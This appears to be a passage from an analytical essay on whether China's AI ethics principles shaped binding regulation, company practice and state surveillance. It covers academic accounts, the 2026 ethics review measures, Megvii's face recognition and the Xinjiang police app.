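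But a ruling party with no interest in Confucius would probably make the same choices if it wanted to stay in power. It would also watch potential opponents closely, put up with false alarms and prefer values that it could interpret for itself. To tell the explanations apart, we need cases where Confucian teaching and Party interest conflict, and Hine and Floridi happen to supply two. They quote Mencius's teaching that a lord who endangers the stability of society should be replaced, and a saying from the *Analects* that a person of noble character can live in harmony without following the crowd. Both passages favour some tolerance of dissent, which the Party suppresses.

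The scholars concede that China's government is not a "monolithic embodiment of Confucianism", since its ambition to lead the world in AI does not fit such an inward-looking philosophy. They also admit that mass surveillance and social credit scoring have more to do with a desire to maintain autocratic rule. They trace even the slogan about seeking progress within stability to an official economic conference in 2011. Confucianism may help explain why the drafters chose the word "harmony" and why paternalism sounds respectable in Chinese policy, but Party interest better explains how the police use cameras.

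### Officials, academics and companies

Hine and Floridi tend to treat the principles as statements by the Chinese government. Qiao-Franco and Zhu describe a more mixed origin in *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022). They find that Chinese ideas about ethical AI emerge from a fairly stable group of officials, academics and company representatives, who learn from one another as they work on shared problems. Political scientists call this a community of practice. Government actors cultivate and lead the group. The expert committee behind the Governance Principles is a good example.

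This gives the principles a possible route to influence that Hine and Floridi largely overlook. A professor who helps write an ethics code may later advise lawmakers, and an executive who does so may take its ideas back to their company. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) gives an example from privacy law. In 2019 Zhang Xinbao, a professor at Renmin University, led an expert draft of the Personal Information Protection Law and then took part in the whole legislative process. The final law somewhat resembles the draft. The example concerns data protection, not the AI principles, but it shows that academics in China can sometimes get their ideas into binding law.

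Qiao-Franco and Zhu explain how ethical concerns form, not whether anyone acts on them. A group under government leadership seems unlikely to challenge the security services over a principle. Chen and Xu, in *State, society, and market*, also reject the idea that China's AI governance is monolithic and driven by the state, but their case studies concern protecting minors and regulating content, so they provide little evidence about police surveillance. MERICS found that genuine concern for AI ethics coexists in China with mass surveillance and ethnic profiling, so the professors may well be sincere and still have no say over what happens in Xinjiang.

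The two accounts largely agree about the meaning of the principles. In *A community-of-practice approach to understanding Chinese policymaking on AI ethics*, Qiao-Franco (2023) explains that principles such as privacy, fairness and inclusiveness resemble Western ones but carry different connotations and philosophical assumptions in China. This supports the Oxford scholars' view that shared words can hide disagreement, though it also suggests the differences do not always result from Party manipulation.

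### The case for dialogue and Hine's later work

Despite their criticism, Hine and Floridi argue that China and the United States should talk. Both governments say they want AI to benefit "the people". The scholars respond that excluding groups at home will cause conflict there, and that hoarding the benefits of AI will cause conflict abroad. They therefore recommend that both sides accept more than one approach to governance and try to agree on concrete shared values. They warn that there will be no chance of progress if the United States refuses to engage because it finds certain uses of AI unacceptable.

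Hine and Floridi admit that this is "easier said than done". Their argument is weakest where it moves from what would benefit people in both countries to what the governments have reason to do. A party that believes it gains from suppressing dissent will not stop because a more inclusive society would be more harmonious, and they themselves blame the desire for political power for many of the obstacles to cooperation.

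Hine's later writing is more wary of pluralism. In the 2023 essay, Hine distinguishes "thin" values from "thick" ones. Governments can easily agree on thin values such as "privacy" and "fairness", but these become thick and contentious when someone has to put them into practice. China calls for respect for each country's own approach to AI governance, and Hine warns that this could amount to a demand that others tolerate abuses. Hine recommends low-level engagement without endorsement, arguing that sanctions were not changing China's behaviour and that constructive engagement with authoritarian governments also had a poor record.

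Hine (2024), in *Governing Silicon Valley and Shenzhen*, is more optimistic, arguing that a human rights framework with room for different values could accommodate both systems. Hine also reports that China was centralising its development and regulation of AI. In 2025, Hine wrote in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* that the early "fragmented authoritarianism" had given way to a more centralised approach with laws for specific technologies. This is an important update to the 2022 paper, in which much depended on what local governments chose to do with national goals.

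Hine's opinion has changed little on other points. In the commentary for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Hine still describes "American values" as ill-defined and used mainly as a weapon against China, and says Chinese talk of pluralism is probably part conviction and part diplomacy. China claims that "the people" now means the whole global community, but Hine notes that the term excludes domestic critics, a group in which the commentary includes the Uyghurs.

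In the 2023 essay, Hine also estimated a 70% chance that within two years China would release a highly influential AI ethics framework for developing countries through the Digital Silk Road, its programme of digital projects abroad. In July 2025, China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which promised to help developing countries design and govern AI. This partly matched Hine's forecast, but it was a general governance plan with few specifics rather than a set of ethics principles.

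Later evidence offers some support for the case for dialogue. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries and identified potential common ground. They too relied on what governments and companies had written, so some of the agreement may be superficial. According to contributors to ChinaFile, the two governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, without meaningful progress, and agreed in May 2026 to start again. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", a goal the two sides can share without agreeing about privacy, harmony or the treatment of Uyghurs.

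## What binding rules, company conduct and surveillance systems show

Since Hine and Floridi finished their paper, Chinese regulators have turned several of the principles into duties for companies. The 2026 rules on AI ethics review repeat wording from the Ethical Norms. There is much less evidence that companies changed their products as a result. The main studies of state surveillance report no case in which the principles or the new rules held back the police.

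### Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

China's first binding rules for particular kinds of AI took effect in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms and in January 2023 for "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media. Both sets of rules apply to providers of online services. The first lets users switch off personalised recommendations. The second requires providers to label realistic synthetic media and remind users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. These duties resemble promises in the principles about choice, consent and telling people when they are dealing with AI. Both sets also require providers to have an ethics review system. A recommendation service that refuses to correct a fault can be fined up to 100,000 yuan.

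The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The internet regulator's draft of the recommendation rules already contained the off switch in August 2021, a month before the Ethical Norms appeared. China's e-commerce law had imposed a similar duty on online shops since 2019.

The Oxford scholars Hine and Floridi doubted that such rules were mainly meant to benefit users. In *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability* (2022), they argued that the draft deepfake rules gave platforms more responsibility for preserving social stability, which could reduce online freedoms. They also saw the draft as a sign that the Party was ready to protect itself against threats from new technologies.

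A labelling rule can protect a woman whose face appears in a fake video and also help a censor remove political satire. The rules put into practice the Governance Principles' call for "societal security", possibly at the expense of human rights. The Party has enough latitude in interpreting the principles to allow this.

Sarah Zhao, a partner at Rimon Law, writes that China's earlier AI regulations focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection, and gave only limited guidance on ethics.

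### How ethics review became compulsory

In September 2023 ten bodies led by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued trial measures on how ethics reviews should work. The measures took effect that December and cover all the sciences, so AI companies come under the same rules as laboratories that experiment on animals or alter human germ cells.

The industry ministry and other agencies then wrote separate measures for AI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the draft to August 2025 and the adoption to 20 March 2026. The ministry announced the final version on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The measures took effect on the day of issue but are still labelled "trial". The table compares the two sets of measures, using the translations in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*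 (2025) and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

| | 2023 measures | 2026 AI measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Universities, research institutes, medical institutions, companies and others | The same kinds of organisation, when they research or develop AI |
| What triggers a review | Human participants, personal data or laboratory animals; risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development | Risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development |
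| Who decides | A committee of at least seven, normally the organisation's own | The organisation's committee or an outside service centre |
| What also needs outside experts | Seven kinds of research, three of which can involve AI | The same three kinds |
| Penalties | Whatever other laws provide | Whatever the cybersecurity, data, privacy and science laws provide |
| State security work | Reviewers must handle it "properly and in accordance with laws and regulations" | No separate clause; the 2023 measures fill any gaps |

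Three kinds of AI system need outside experts: systems that join humans and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness; and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people.

Reviewers must check far more specific points than the principles covered, such as whether developers chose their training data by reasonable standards, whether users can intervene in the system, and whether logs make it possible to trace responsibility. They can reject a project, or suspend or end one they have already approved. The 2023 measures also let anyone report a violation to the organisation or the responsible authority, which the Ethical Norms did not.

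The wording of the 2026 measures is the best evidence so far that the principles influenced binding rules. Article 1 lists the aims as fairness, justice, harmony and safety, in the same words and order as Article 1 of the Ethical Norms. Article 3 keeps the five principles of the 2023 measures, with slight changes, and adds two: protecting privacy and security, and ensuring that AI is controllable and trustworthy. Both additions are among the six basic requirements of the Ethical Norms. The drafters did not list the Ethical Norms among their legal sources and may have drawn on stock official phrases, but such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

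### Exemptions, penalties and the police

The requirement for outside experts has a large exemption. Developers may not need them if their system must already be registered or approved under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or generative AI, and that process covers ethics. Companies must often register systems that can sway public opinion, so regulators who mainly check content may replace ethics experts in many of the most important cases.

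The measures set no fines of their own. A company that skips a review risks punishment mainly if an authority can show a breach of one of the other laws. The science law, as revised in 2021, lets authorities stop unethical research and recover public money spent on it. Geopolitechs adds that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm, though the measures themselves do not require this. If regulators insist on it, it could matter more than the penalty clause, because a company would need the review to bring its product to market.

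Both sets of measures cover research and development, and neither exempts the police by name. A company building a face recognition system for the police would therefore seem to need a review if the system posed the listed risks, but a police bureau that bought the finished system would not obviously need one. The clause on national security does not make clear whether a committee could see or reject a secret project. A science committee of the Central Military Commission helped issue the 2023 measures, but the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, did not.

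A committee that did review a police system might still approve it, because public order is one of the interests the measures protect. CSET's translation of the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, describes one purpose of the reviews as confirming that technology does not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". A reviewer with that aim would have little reason to object to surveillance of the Party's critics.

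The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, writes AI ethics into national legislation but adds little of substance. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the new Article 20 commits the state to improving AI ethical norms and to supporting research, computing power and training data. It gives companies no ethical duty. The Library of Congress (2026), in *China*, reports that the amendment raises the maximum fine for an ordinary network operator from 100,000 to 2 million yuan, but this fine is for cybersecurity failures such as a large data leak.

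### A six-month trial and more guidance

It is still unclear whether ethics review works in practice. The industry ministry ran a pilot from 1 June to 30 November 2026 in regions with national zones for AI innovation. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) linked the pilot to growing concern about algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI. In August, vice minister Xin Guobin said the government was organising reviews in several cities, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

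*MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the pilot's tasks. Each province nominated one or two cities. Provincial authorities had to arrange at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects, and cities were to help write standards and contribute to a database of risk cases. The cities' reports were not due until after the pilot ended, so they could not yet show how many projects reviewers had rejected or changed.

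Regions that do well can expect official praise and preferential funding. Under fragmented authoritarianism, these rewards give local politicians a reason to hold reviews, but not necessarily to stop a profitable project. A minimum of three expert reviews in six months is also low for a province with a large AI industry.

Meanwhile, official bodies have kept issuing non-binding guidance. In May 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee released guidelines on AI ethics and safety, which the World Internet Conference (2026) describes as a "principle-based and reference technical document". *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (中国宁波网, 2026), an article on a Ningbo news site, reports that the science ministry published guidelines for developers of intelligent robots on 30 November. Under these guidelines, robots should identify themselves as robots, people should be able to pause or stop them, and developers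 should not optimise them for longer use or stronger emotional attachment.

This last instruction is much more precise than anything in the 2019 principles about harmony between people and machines. An outsider with access to a company's training targets could check whether its engineers followed it.

### Whether companies changed their products

Few outsiders have that kind of access, and evidence from inside Chinese companies is scarce. A typical public sign of change is a new committee. The social networking app Soul set one up for AI ethics and governance in June 2026, according to *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026) from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻. That does not show that Soul withdrew or redesigned anything. The announcement came less than three months after the new measures on ethics committees, so the binding rules are a more likely cause than the 2019 principles.

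Research that might fill the gap has become harder to do. Hendrix (2026), in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, interviewed the scholars Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo, who began fieldwork in China in 2015 and ran a large, nationally representative survey in person. Stockmann said such work was no longer possible because surveys could not include political questions.

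Their findings also suggest that a company might improve its privacy protections because it fears losing customers. Many of the people they surveyed tried to protect their privacy on their phones. When users felt too closely watched or censored, some moved to other platforms, and companies sometimes responded. A company might also collect less data because a regulator had rebuked it, as happened to Baidu and Alipay. A researcher would have to rule out both explanations before crediting the AI principles.

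Chen and Xu give companies and the public a larger role than the Oxford scholars do. They argue that the state, the market and society jointly produce China's AI rules, and that social and commercial pressures explain important parts of them. They base this argument on laws, policies, company statements and other documents, which they sorted by the people involved, the norms and the tools of governance. In the version they submitted to the journal, they name Hine and Floridi's paper as an example of the "ideologically informed simplifications" they want to correct.

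This is a fair warning against treating every Chinese rule as a tool of repression. Parents do worry about their children's gaming, and the state has its own reasons to listen to them. But the argument offers little evidence that the AI principles shaped practice. Chen and Xu trace the anti-addiction rules, one of their two cases, back to 2005, fourteen years before the Beijing AI Principles, and find that regulators adapted existing tools to AI. They also say that politically sensitive fields need separate study, and note that methods developed for less sensitive purposes later spread to areas such as algorithmic surveillance and predictive policing.

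Megvii, whose Yin Qi helped to write the Governance Principles, shows how hard it is to judge whether a company follows its own AI principles. It published them in July 2019. In December 2020 the Washington Post and IPVM, a research firm that covers the surveillance industry, revealed an internal Huawei report on a joint test of Megvii's face recognition software. The software had passed a test of an alarm triggered by Uyghur faces. Megvii replied that it did not design its systems to target or label ethnic groups, and Huawei said that the report described only a test.

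The Huawei report dated from January 2018, eighteen months before Megvii's principles, so it does not show that Megvii violated them. It does show the kind of product the principles would have had to rule out. To test whether they changed Megvii's practice, we would need to know whether it removed the function after July 2019, and the companies' replies do not establish this.

### The Xinjiang police app

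The same problem of dates affects the most detailed technical evidence on state surveillance. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a phone app that officials in Xinjiang use to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, one of the region's main surveillance systems. Its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* explains how it enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer the app, taking it apart to learn how it works. They recreated many of the app's screens from the source code, and a person who knew the app recognised them.

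The app had three main uses: collecting personal information, reporting suspicious activity and prompting officials to investigate people the system had flagged. Officials recorded details as small as a person's exact height and the colour of their car, and the system linked these to the person's identity number. It flagged people who used more electricity than normal, carried a phone registered to someone else or left their home area without permission. The app also treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Authorities detained some of the people the system flagged and sent them to political education camps.

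The app did not require officials to explain why they were collecting data or to ask for consent, which conflicts with all three sets of principles. The evidence of discrimination is more complicated. Some entries concerned religious behaviour, such as donating to mosques, but most of the behaviour that counted as suspicious was unrelated to religion or ethnicity, and the system seems to have collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. The discrimination lay partly in the decision to use such an intrusive system there and in whom the authorities then detained. An ethics committee that checked only whether the software sorted people by ethnicity could easily miss it.

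Human Rights Watch had no password, so it could not log in or connect to the central servers. It learned what officials entered and what kinds of behaviour the system flagged, but could not observe the central system in operation. The investigation also cannot show what effect the AI principles had, because the version it examined came out in November 2017, before any of them existed.

The organisation also found that many, perhaps all, of the practices appeared to violate Chinese law. This is better evidence of the principles' likely effect than the app's conflict with them. If the police could ignore binding law, voluntary principles would have had little chance of stopping them.

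### Policing and censorship after the principles

More recent evidence shows that the state still uses AI for surveillance and has extended this to newer technology. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by the Australian government, reported in *The Party's AI* (December 2025) that Chinese authorities were using AI in policing, courts and prisons. It also described work on language models that analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages. The stated aim was to help the state monitor communications.

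In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags politically sensitive writing. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and police corruption. The dataset did not show who had built the system, but a reference to "public opinion work" suggested that the system served the government's censorship goals.

These findings show that the principles did not end surveillance or censorship, and the work on minority languages is hard to reconcile with the principles' promises about discrimination. The principles may still have had some effect, because the findings would be unlikely to include plans that the police abandoned. A better test would compare versions of one police system from before and after 2019, looking for any data that officials had stopped collecting and for internal records of why they stopped.
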